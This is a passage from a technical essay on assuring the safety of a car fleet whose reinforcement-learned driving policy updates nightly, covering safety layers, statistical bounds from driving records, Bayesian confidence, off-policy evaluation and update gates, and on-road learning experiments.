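A learner can become dependent on the layer if it is rewarded for the layer's corrections. Suppose the policy requests braking at 0.5 m/s² behind the lorry, the layer brakes at 2 m/s², and the car ends up with a good gap and a good reward. If the algorithm credits that reward to the request for 0.5 m/s², the policy will make the same request more often. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe actions can become part of an optimal policy in this way, but they don't consider it a problem as long as the shield stays active.

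Phan and colleagues measured a related effect on an inverted pendulum. They trained policies with two algorithms for a million steps each. In one version, the baseline controller's action replaced every unsafe action the learner proposed, and the learner trained on the replacement. In the other, the learner received a large penalty for the unsafe proposal itself. They then tested each policy from 1,000 starting points and ended a run at the first unsafe proposal. The policies trained on replacements proposed an unsafe action in every run, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised policies completed all 500 steps in every run. A policy that trains only on corrected actions apparently doesn't learn which of its own proposals are unsafe.

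In theory, dependence does no harm if the layer alone is responsible for the safety goal, as in an ASIL decomposition that assigns the full requirement to the layer. In practice, the layer will fail on a small fraction of demands, so failures increase in proportion to the number of demands. If it fails on one demand in a million and the policy requires intervention once every ten hours, a failure occurs every 10 million hours, or about every 18 years in the fleet of 1,000 cars. If the policy has come to require intervention once a minute, the fleet has a failure every 11 days.

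The obvious remedy is to penalise interventions, which Krasowski and colleagues recommend where possible. A simple constant penalty was enough in their benchmarks, but they caution that it might fail elsewhere, for instance because the learner finds a way to avoid the penalty without becoming safer. Penalties can also distort the task. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the penalised learners learned to take a detour, and only a learner without penalties found the shortest route.

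By contrast, the later paper *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favours retraining on the baseline controller's actions, because this does not require simulating what the neural controller would have done. That preference seems to conflict with the pendulum result, but the retraining starts from an already trained controller and mixes in samples from its original training, which may prevent the same dependence. In any case, a penalty only makes unsafe proposals less likely, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active after training even when the learner has been penalised. There is even less reason to switch it off if the policy continues to learn in the car.

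## Evidence from testing and accumulated driving

A proof about the safety layer doesn't establish how hard the car actually brakes, how often the layer fails when the policy needs it, or how often another driver cuts in so closely that no layer can help. Engineers get these numbers from simulation, test tracks and driving on public roads.

When the policy is frozen, these sources complement each other. In simulation, a team can repeat the lorry's cut-in 100,000 times with different gaps and speeds without hurting anyone, but the result depends on the models of the traffic, sensors and brakes. On a test track, the brakes and radar are real, but the team picks the situations and has time for perhaps a thousand runs. Public roads supply real situations in their real proportions, but dangerous ones are rare. The team can keep adding to the same record for years as long as neither the policy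 nor its surroundings change, but in the example fleet each policy's record ends after a day.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose that dangerous events happen independently of each other at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. For the car-following function, an event could be any violation of the safety goal for braking. As in the calculation for proven-in-use credit, the probability of driving $n$ hours without an event is $e^{-\lambda n}$. For 95% confidence instead of 70%, the upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

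$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A single event in the same period raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

The fleet of 1,000 cars drives 1,500 hours on each day's policy. If no event occurs that day, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is 3/1,500, or 0.002 an hour. A policy that causes an event every 500 hours on average, or three a day across the fleet, would still have a 5% chance of a day without one. To lower the limit to 10⁻⁷ an hour, the fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without an event on one unchanged policy, which would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

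The 10⁻⁷ figure is only an illustration. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets, such as 10⁻⁸ an hour for ASIL D, but they apply to random hardware failures. Engineers calculate whether a design meets them from the known failure rates of its components and how the circuit combines those components. For software, the standard relies on development methods instead of a target rate. A tolerable rate for the car-following function would also depend on how many violations of the safety goal end in a crash, and probably most of them wouldn't.

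Adding up the days bounds only the average rate of all the policies. If policy $i$ has rate $\lambda_i$ and drives $t_i$ hours, a clean record has probability $e^{-\sum \lambda_i t_i}$. After a clean year of 547,500 hours, the average is at most about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, but the rate of one of the 365 policies may still have been as high as 0.002 an hour. To extend the average to tomorrow, the manufacturer would have to assume that the learning process produces policies of the same mixed quality all year, which could prove false when it first snows.

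The assumption that tests are independent is also questionable. A thousand cars running the same policy in the same fog are closer to one test than to a thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the statistics to such cases. In its driving example, a record with some failures can eventually support more confidence than might be expected, plausibly because an unbroken run of successes can't show whether the tests differed from one another.

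### Mileage as evidence, in 2016 and now

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, does the calculation in miles. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and 3 divided by that rate gives 275 million miles without a fatality. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 vehicles driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The example fleet, which covers about 100,000 miles a day, would take seven and a half years, without an update in that time. Kalra and Paddock found that some claims about deaths and injuries would require hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

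Engineers soon pointed out that the required mileage depends on which events are counted. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, suggests counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from killing anyone. By Bishop's reading of RAND's graph, this cuts the requirement to a million miles. The example fleet would take ten days to drive that far, but no policy lasts more than one day. Counting crashes also assumes that the new vehicles' crashes are no more severe than those of human drivers.

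Kalra and Paddock wrote before autonomous vehicles carried the public. Ten years later, deployed fleets have their own records, and Waymo's is the best documented. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues. In the first, which covers 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below. The later comparison covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles also found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than in the overall driving population,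 and 86% and 90% fewer than for recent cars with modern driver assistance.

These results are strong evidence about what happened, regardless of which software versions were driving. The rate for 56.7 million miles is an average over those versions. Using it to predict how the next version will drive requires assuming that new releases don't make the driving worse, and Waymo tests each release beforehand to support that assumption. The nightly update in the example doesn't go through a comparable release. Deaths also remain hard to assess, because the 200 million miles that Waymo reached in February 2026 would fall short of RAND's 275 million even if nobody had died in them.

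### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-event bound does not account for the prior belief in safety that rigorous engineering supports. Bayesian inference expresses that belief as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown event rate, and updates it with the driving record. "95% confidence" then means a 95% probability that the rate is low enough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) stresses that this is radically different from the classical meaning, which concerns how often a bad system would pass the test.

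Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, though, and a mathematically convenient curve may contain optimism that nobody intended. *Conservative Bayesian inference* therefore asks the assessor for only one or two statements and works out the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Suppose the assessor is confident to degree $\theta$ that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is at most $p$, which is larger. In the worst case, the good policies sit exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the bad ones just above $p$, where they are hardest to expose. After $n$ clean hours the confidence is

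$$C = \frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-pn}} .$$

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate that 69 million miles are enough for RAND's problem, instead of 275 million, given 90% prior confidence that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than the target.

For the fleet, let $p$ be 10⁻⁷ an hour and $\varepsilon$ 10⁻⁹ in the same formula, again with 90% prior confidence. Reaching 95% takes about 7.5 million hours, or 5,000 days on one policy. One clean day raises the confidence from 90% to 90.001%, so almost all of the assessor's justified confidence in today's policy has to come from evidence gathered before it drove. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list posting by one of the researchers behind this line of work, makes the general point that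 confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence beforehand.

Small doubts in the prior can also dominate the risk. In a talk, Strigini (2025) considered a system with a claimed accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission and a 10% chance that the claim is wrong. If the accident probability is 10⁻² when the claim is wrong, the overall figure is about 10⁻³, ten thousand times the claim. He suggests looking for a backup claim that holds even if the main one fails. With a backup of 10⁻⁴, the overall figure drops to about 10⁻⁵. A fixed safety layer is the natural backup for a learning component, provided that whatever invalidates the main claim leaves the layer intact. *How to reason about Risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where the pre-operation assessment was badly wrong.

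### Confidence for a limited period

A manufacturer doesn't need to know on the first day that a policy will be safe for 55 years. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* argued in 2014 that aircraft certification has to give confidence only for perhaps the first six months and the few aircraft then in service, and that those months supply evidence for the next period. Bishop and colleagues turn this idea into a method for vehicles.

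In the simplest form of the method, the assessor states only a probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. The method then gives the lowest possible probability of no mishap over a future period, which depends on how long that period is relative to the safe operation so far.

| Future driving, as a multiple of past safe driving | Prior probability of no fault needed for 95% confidence |
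|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

If the fleet froze its policy and the assessor started with 92% confidence, thirty days without a mishap would give 95% confidence that the next 150 days would also be free of mishaps. This *confidence horizon* is five times as long as the period already observed, but a growing fleet uses it up faster because more cars share the same allowance of driving. When a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the factor of 5 shrinks to 1.45 in calendar time.

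If the fleet gets a new policy every morning, its driving record starts again from zero each day. An assessor with 82% prior confidence could be 95% sure of a safe afternoon after a safe morning of equal length, but the next morning the figure is back at 82%. The prediction reaches far enough ahead for a policy that lasts a day, but every day begins with hours of driving before there is any evidence about the new policy.

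Even 82% is optimistic for cars on public roads, since Bishop and colleagues don't expect substantial confidence that such cars are faultless. They instead use a small bound on the accident rate as an approximation for early operation. In their example, 80% confidence in at most one accident per 100 million kilometres justifies about 100 vehicle-months of test driving before the approximation becomes too rough. This assumes that the vehicles go on being used in the same way.

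### When one policy's record counts for the next

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety across industries, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find this too strict, since most small changes leave a reliable system reliable. They replace the rule with an explicit assumption. If $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the unknown failure probabilities of the old and the new version, the assessor has to justify a value for

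$$P(X_B \le X_A) = \varphi .$$

In its strongest form, the assumption adds that $\varphi$ is the same however good or bad version A is. A simple bound then follows for any target $p$:

$$P(X_B \le p \mid \text{record of A}) \;\ge\; P(X_A \le p \mid \text{record of A}) - (1-\varphi).$$

If the record makes the assessor 95% confident in A and $\varphi$ is 0.98, the assessor's confidence in B is at least 93% before B has driven at all.

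The manufacturer can count the fleet's hours from yesterday as evidence for today's policy if it can give a probability $\varphi$ that today's policy, in today's traffic, causes dangerous events no more often than yesterday's did, and if that probability doesn't depend on how good yesterday's policy was. Salako and colleagues found that without the second condition, a longer record for the earlier system, A, at first reduces the driving that the later system, B, needs, then increases it without limit. In their road example, B needed the least driving when A's record was around 500 million miles. Beyond that, the worst case is an extraordinarily good A followed by a mediocre B, which the first condition doesn't exclude. Learning may well produce that pattern, because as a policy gets better, changes to it become more likely to make it worse.

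Repeated updates make this harder still. If each night's update has a 0.95 probability of being no worse than the last, and the nights are independent, the chance that every update in a fortnight was no worse is below one half. To keep the total doubt over a year at 5%, the manufacturer would need a $\varphi$ of about 0.99986 every night. The true safety need not decline like this, because a later improvement can repair an earlier setback, but the argument still loses its support. This is a reason to compare each new policy with one fixed, well-known policy instead of with yesterday's. Statistical tests of one policy against another can supply part of the evidence for that comparison.

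Salako and colleagues also suggest that a high $\varphi$ might come from bug fixing, where the developers know which failures they have removed, or from adding a safety monitor. If the monitor works as intended, the new system fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too. This argument applies to adding a safety layer to a bare policy, but not to replacing one learned policy with another behind the same layer. The new policy may brake earlier for lorries but later for motorcycles, so a higher expected reward doesn't support a high $\varphi$ either.

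In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) work through an example of how much evidence might remain useful after a milder change, when an unchanged vehicle moves from winter to summer driving. Adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9%, so they set $\varphi$ at 0.9. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They say software updates and retraining raise the same problem, but leave changes to the system for future work. A nightly update is the harder case, and it may coincide with a change of season.

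Driving records must be detailed enough to support the safety claims based on them. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine a monitor that either allows or overrides the planned driving, much like a safety layer. Their synthetic log has 50,000 decisions, including two missed interventions and two unnecessary ones. A coarser log would show only that there were four failures, and they find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They recommend recording the software version and driving conditions with each decision where practicable.

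If the safety layer brakes and no accident follows, even a perfect log doesn't show that braking was necessary. Establishing that requires simulating what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on the simulation model. Salako and Muhammad also assume a stable mix of situations, which the layer doesn't face while the policy keeps changing.

### Measuring the parts instead of the whole car

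*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* offers an alternative to proving safety by mileage for fixed designs. BMW measures the parts and combines the results in a statistical model. It used this method to assess a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The document uses the term "approval trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by mileage.

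A simplified example has three independent sensors, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. The framework estimates each failure probability as (misses + 1)/(trials + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The probability that two or more fail together is then about

$$\frac{1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 3}{1002^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

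Testing the complete system as a black box would take roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. The hundredfold reduction in testing comes entirely from the design and the assumption of independence. If heavy spray blinded two sensors at once in one in 10,000 encounters, the true probability would be about ten times higher. The framework therefore models shared causes explicitly where the engineers can identify them.

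For a whole scenario, such as a vehicle partly blocking the lane, the injury rate is a product:

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i .$$

Here $\lambda_s$ is how often the scenario occurs, $p_b$ the probability that the car reacts wrongly, $p_c$ the probability that this leads to a collision, and $p_i$ the probability that somebody is injured. The team takes the situations from fleet data, re-enacts them 1,000 times on a track to measure the sensors, and uses all this data in a simulation with 100,000 random samples. In the framework's illustrative figures, each encounter has a 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ probability of causing severe injury or death. At one encounter every 50 hours, this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about seven times the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the same example.

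In the example, the car's own speed contributed most to the risk, so the engineers capped how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane. A policy that learned to pass queues faster would invalidate the risk calculation unless the cap were enforced outside the policy. In principle, a learning component could serve as the framework's "comfort channel", which handles normal driving while simpler sensor channels provide monitoring and can brake. This arrangement is much like a policy under a safety layer, but the component's choice of speed and distance would still affect the risk.

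Measurements of the vehicle's parts stay valid for longer than evidence from accumulated mileage, because a new policy does not change the brakes or sensors. The sensor measurements apply only within the range of distances and speeds the team tested. Measurements of the parts are the most useful testing evidence for the example fleet.

### Simulators, scenario lists and traffic that reacts

With such measurements in a simulator, a team could test each policy overnight. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once every 50 hours. Thirty million hours of driving would then include 600,000 cut-ins, which would take about 1,700 hours to simulate at ten seconds each. About 200 computers running in real time could finish in one night. If the policy and its layer avoided a collision every time, the zero-event bound for this one hazard would be 10⁻⁷ per hour. The remaining problem would be whether the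 simulation is accurate.

*TeraSim* (2025) shows how hard it is to judge a simulator's realism from its own results. It generates traffic continuously, because tests on a fixed list of scenarios reveal little about real crash rates. In about 6,000 test episodes, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The planner may be that poor, or the simulated drivers may be more aggressive than real ones. The test also gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so a real car might do worse. Only a comparison with the same planner's crashes on real roads could show how accurate the simulated rate is. When crashes are rare, that comparison requires too many miles of driving, so teams compare quantities they can measure more often, such as braking distances or the gaps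 that drivers accept when changing lanes.

A comparison of that kind is valid for the driving that produced it. Suppose the team checked the simulator against recordings with gaps of 50 to 80 metres, and over the winter the policy shifts to gaps of 35 metres. The simulator will still produce a collision rate, but nobody has checked how well it models sensor errors or other drivers at that distance. The manufacturer could confine the policy to the range it has checked, but would lose some of the adaptation it wanted.

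Coverage is a separate problem because, according to the BMW framework, no known method can guarantee a complete list of hazardous scenarios. The zero-event bound gives a rough limit on how often unlisted scenarios occur. If the team fixes its list and the fleet then drives 1,500 hours without meeting anything outside it, that limit is once every 500 hours, with 95% confidence. A longer record lowers the limit, but a new policy can lead the car into situations that the old one avoided, such as driving for minutes in a lorry's blind spot because air resistance is lower there.

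Other drivers also respond to how the car drives, for example by pulling into a longer gap. If cut-ins double from one every 50 hours to one every 25, each would have to be half as likely to end in a collision for the risk to stay the same. A simulation that replays recorded traffic misses this effect, because the recorded drivers behave the same whatever the car does. The simulated drivers have to react to the car, and the team has to validate their reactions as well. The effect stays local with 1,000 cars, but with a million, drivers may learn that this model always yields and start to cut in more boldly everywhere. According to the framework, introducing an automated system may itself shift the mix of hazards. A policy that learns from the altered traffic will shift it further.

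## Evidence that each policy update is no less safe

A manufacturer that can't demonstrate the safety of each updated policy from scratch can try to show that the policy is no less safe than a baseline an assessor has already accepted. The baseline stays frozen, so earlier test results still apply to it, and its safety claim extends to an updated policy as long as the comparison holds. The *update gate* is the test that an updated policy must pass before it may control the vehicle. If the policy fails, the fleet keeps its current one, so a strict gate slows improvement without reducing safety, at least while the roads and cars stay much the same.

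### Judging a policy from another policy's driving

Ideally, the gate would judge a candidate before it drives anywhere. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how one policy would perform from recordings of another, usually by *importance sampling*. Suppose the fleet has recorded $n$ stretches of driving under an older policy $\pi_b$, and $C_i$ is 1 if the car came dangerously close to another vehicle in stretch $i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimated cost of the candidate $\pi$ is

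$$\hat J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, C_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the candidate would choose the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would. The traffic's behaviour cancels out of this ratio because an action in a given state has the same consequences whichever policy chose it, so engineers don't need a model of other drivers to calculate the weight.

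In a simple example with one decision, the old policy brakes gently in 20% of cut-ins and firmly in 80%, while the candidate would brake gently in 40% and firmly in 60%. In 1,000 cut-ins recorded under the old policy, 10 of the 200 gentle responses and 8 of the 800 firm ones ended dangerously close. To match the candidate's braking rates, each gentle case counts double and each firm case counts three quarters. The estimate for the candidate is therefore (10 × 2 + 8 × 0.75)/1,000, or 2.6%, against 1.8% for the old policy, so the candidate looks worse before it has been driven on the road.

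This works only because the old policy sometimes braked gently. Otherwise, the recordings would contain no information about gentle braking. The cars must therefore keep some randomness in their driving and log the probability of each action. If a car has a safety layer, it must also log both the action the policy proposed and the action that reached the brakes. The test vehicle in *Beyond Safe Execution* stored both.

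The weights also multiply over time. Suppose the candidate differs only slightly from the old policy, with the squared ratio averaging 1.01 per decision, and makes ten decisions a second. By a common rule of thumb, a ten-second recording is then worth $1/1.01^{100}$, or about 37%, of a recording of the candidate itself. A one-minute recording is worth about 1/390, and a ten-minute one practically nothing. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) reduces the problem by dropping the ratios for states that don't affect the outcome, which for car-following might be the seconds spent on an empty road.

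### Confidence bounds and the Seldonian form

The difference between 2.6% and 1.8% could be due to chance, so the gate needs an upper bound as well as an estimate. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how Thomas and colleagues derived confidence bounds for importance sampling in 2015 and used them for *high-confidence policy improvement*. Their algorithm searches for a better policy but returns one only if its performance is, with high probability, no lower than a set level. It searches on one part of the data and tests on another, because a policy chosen for doing well on certain recordings will look better on them than it really is.

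*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), which deals with decisions that each stand alone, uses a bound by Maurer and Pontil to decide when to deploy a new model. For costs, the bound says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J_C(\pi) \;\le\; \hat J_C(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted costs and $b$ is the largest value a weighted cost can take.

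Thomas and colleagues later put the idea in a more general form, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if

$$\Pr\big(g(A(D)) > 0\big) \le \delta .$$

Here $A(D)$ is the policy that algorithm $A$ returns for the data $D$, and $g$ is positive if that policy violates the safety constraint. For the update gate, a suitable constraint is $g(\pi) = J_C(\pi) - J_C(\pi_0) - \varepsilon$, where $\pi_0$ is the baseline and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Without the tolerance, a candidate exactly as safe as the baseline would almost never pass. The algorithm may also return no solution, and the fleet then keeps its old policy.

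The value of $\delta$ limits how often the gate lets an unacceptable policy through, but not how dangerous that policy can be.

### Why rare crashes leave the bounds loose

Suppose the fleet drives 1,500 hours a day, cut into 540,000 ten-second stretches, and a day passes with no dangerous event. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first two terms of the bound are zero and the last is $8.6\,b/n$. Even if the candidate is identical to the old policy, so that every weight is 1, the limit is about 0.006 events an hour, nearly three times what the fleet would get from an event-free day of driving with the candidate itself. If weights can reach 10, the limit is 0.06, or one event every 17 hours.

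If the old policy crashes once in a million hours, a day's recordings almost certainly contain no crash. The estimated crash rate is then zero for every candidate policy, including one that would crash ten times as often.

Experiments on standard problems confirm how much data these methods need. In *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), the lower bound of Thomas and colleagues stayed close to zero at every sample size tested, while the paper's own bound rose to 0.85 on the same relative scale. According to the paper, the older method can need ten million recorded trajectories to produce a tight bound. At ten seconds each, the fleet would have to drive for about 19 days to record them.

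Tighter bounds require stronger assumptions. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) assumes that the true value function belongs to a family chosen in advance. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) uses learned models of the environment and needs far less data, but its confidence levels are only approximate. In a safety case, each assumption would need its own evidence.

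These methods can also underestimate risk when they are applied to crashes instead of rewards. Thomas and colleagues truncate large weights. This is harmless with non-negative rewards, because it can only make the policy look worse, but it makes the policy look better when the method scores harmful events. A near-collision whose weight is cut from 50 to 5, for example, counts for only a tenth of what it should. Engineers can avoid this by scoring the stretches of driving without an event, but then the random variation in the weights is much larger than an event rate of one in a million.

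Testing the candidate on the road removes the need for importance weights, but crashes are still rare. Suppose the gate should accept an equally safe candidate 90% of the time and one twice as dangerous at most 5% of the time. If the baseline's event rate is known exactly, the trial must run until the baseline would have produced about 13 events. At one event per 100,000 hours, that takes 1.3 million hours of driving, or nearly two and a half years for the whole fleet. If the event is hard braking, which happens once every ten hours, the trial takes 130 hours, less than a tenth of the fleet's daily driving. Manufacturers will therefore want to compare frequent events like hard braking and short gaps, but then they have to show that these events rise and fall with crashes.

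### 365 tests a year

A gate that wrongly accepts a worse policy 5% of the time sounds reasonably strict until it runs every night. If all 365 candidates in a year were in truth worse, about 18 would get through. To keep the chance of any wrong acceptance in the year below 5%, each test may err with a probability of only

$$1 - 0.95^{1/365} \approx 0.00014 .$$

The stricter test needs only about 2.6 times as many recordings to keep the last term of the bound above at the same size, because the amount of data required grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

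A fleet that goes on learning has no fixed number of tests. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows one way to divide the error budget over an unlimited sequence, by using error probabilities of the form

$$\delta_t = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta_t = \delta$$

The paper calls an algorithm *$\delta$-safe* if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it executes meets the cost limits. This covers every policy that customers ride with, not only the final one. If night $t$ gets the share $\delta_t = 6\delta/(\pi^2 t^2)$ (here $\pi$ is the number 3.14) and the total $\delta$ is 5%, the first night's test may err with probability 0.03, the tenth night's with 0.0003 and the 365th night's with about two in ten million. From the fifteenth night on, these shares are stricter than an equal split over one year.

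Medical software raises the same problem. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) starts from the American regulator's practice of approving only locked algorithms and reviewing each update separately. It proposes automatic approval policies that use *alpha-investing*, in which each test uses up part of an error budget and a successful test restores some of it. In simulations, these policies limited bad approvals while approving most of the useful changes. They assume that the population and data source stay constant, which isn't true of a vehicle fleet going into winter.

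Retries count as tests too. If the learning software makes small changes to a rejected candidate until one version passes, ten attempts a night mean 3,650 tests a year.

Salako and colleagues' method for reusing driving records requires the probability that an accepted policy is no worse than the baseline. A low error rate doesn't give this probability, which also depends on the share of candidates that are acceptable. Suppose the gate passes 80% of the acceptable candidates and 5% of the worse ones. If nine candidates in ten are acceptable, fewer than 1% of the accepted policies are worse than the baseline. If only one in ten is acceptable, 36% are worse. A low share of acceptable candidates becomes more likely as the policy improves.

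### Drift when each policy is compared with the last

Every practical test has some tolerance, so small losses in safety can add up. If the gate compares each candidate with the previous day's policy and allows a 1% higher event rate, the rate can grow by a factor of $1.01^{365}$, or about 38, in a year, even if every test result is correct. Even a tolerance of 0.1% allows a 44% increase. In the medical software study's simulations, this gradual decline through approved changes, termed *bio-creep*, occurred regularly whenever the approval policy had no guaranteed error rate.

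Comparing every candidate with the same frozen baseline stops the accumulation, since the 1% then applies to the whole year, but the comparison gets harder as the policies diverge. If the average squared ratio per decision grows from 1.01 to 1.1, a ten-second recording of the baseline becomes about 5,000 times less useful for the comparison than at 1.01. New recordings of the baseline also stop once all the cars have switched to later policies, and recordings from July are weak evidence about driving in January.

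The manufacturer could keep the baseline policy in 100 of the 1,000 cars as a control group. Both groups would then drive in the same snow and holiday traffic, but the owners of those 100 cars would have cars that don't learn. The manufacturer could occasionally replace the baseline with a newer policy, but only after a full assessment. Otherwise, the drift would start again, though more slowly.

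### Experiments on real vehicles

Online learning in real cars goes back at least to *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes* (Riedmiller, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2007), in which a car learned on board to follow a GPS track in an area without obstacles. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) describe their work in *Learning to Drive in a Day* as the first use of deep reinforcement learning in a full-size car. They taught a modified Renault Twizy, a small two-seater, to stay in its lane along 250 metres of road. The reward was forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. Between attempts, the onboard computer updated the neural networks for about 25 seconds while the driver steered the car back to the middle of the lane. One version learned from raw camera images in 35 attempts over 299 metres and then needed one intervention on the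 test. Another learned from compressed images in 11 attempts over 196 metres and needed none. A baseline that drove straight ahead at constant speed needed 11 interventions. Kendall and colleagues report the best result for each version, so a typical run may have been worse.

The method closest to an update gate comes from Tsinghua University and its partners. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) pairs a learned policy with a rule-based one. The learned policy intervenes only when the rule-based policy seems to handle a situation poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends this to a system that improves with data it collects while driving. Cao, Jiang and colleagues claim that more training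 never makes the system worse and that it matches or outperforms the default policy at every stage. They evaluated it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they also demonstrated at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing.

This design makes the comparison inside the car, one situation at a time, instead of comparing whole policies once a night. The guarantee depends on the confidence estimates. In a rare situation, the car has few examples, so a cautious estimate leaves the default policy in control. That is the safe choice, but it means the system improves least where improvement matters most. Choosing between policies thousands of times per trip also makes the repeated-test problem severe. The guarantee concerns expected performance, which is much easier to support with a demonstration than a claim about rare crashes.

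Training in real traffic has so far relied on a human who can take over. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with an untrained policy on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Instead of using a reward, the algorithm assigned a value of +1 to the human's actions during takeovers and -1 to the actions the policy had proposed. The takeover rate fell over the first 40,000 steps, jumped at about 50,000 when the scenes became more complex, and fell again. From about 80,000 steps the vehicle completed the route alone. The paper reports about two hours of training, although 100,000 steps at ten per second would take 2.8 hours. The team's related paper, *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), describes a road experiment with the same routes, step count and duration, so the two papers may well report the same drives.

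In *Beyond Safe Execution*, an unmanned vehicle learned while a safety layer corrected its actions. The policy's success rate without these corrections rose from 85% to 100% on the task with one blocked side, and from 65% to 100% on a figure-of-eight around two obstacles. On an unfamiliar cornering layout it succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 55% for a policy that had only imitated demonstrations. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. The experiment therefore shows that the policy learned the tasks, but it can't establish a low accident rate.

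| Experiment | Did the parameters change on the road? | Supervision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Yes, between attempts | Safety driver | About 0.5 km of training |
| Cao and colleagues (2023) | It improves with driving data, but the abstract doesn't specify where the updates ran | Default policy as fallback | No figure in the abstract |
| *From Learning to Mastery* | Yes, with training on a GPU | Human driver | Not reported, but about 56 km if the average speed was 20 km/h |
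| *Beyond Safe Execution* | Yes, then frozen for the cornering test | Safety layer | Not reported, with figure-of-eight runs of about 15 seconds |

Much of the other work on learning directly in the real world uses model cars. *ReBound* (2026) reviews several such projects, including one in which a model-based supervisor guaranteed safety and another in which a conventional controller brought the vehicle back whenever it left the track.

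Two other projects put learned policies into full-size vehicles but trained them beforehand. *DriveZero* (2026) reports on a small fleet in dense city traffic, using a policy trained in simulation on scenes from recorded logs. *MILER* (2026) trained a policy in simulation with one vehicle's wheelbase and got comparable results on that vehicle on a dry day and on a second vehicle, with a different mass, on a rainy evening. This is some evidence against the need for learning in the car, since a frozen policy handled the kind of differences that online learning is supposed to address.

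### Rising reward with falling safety

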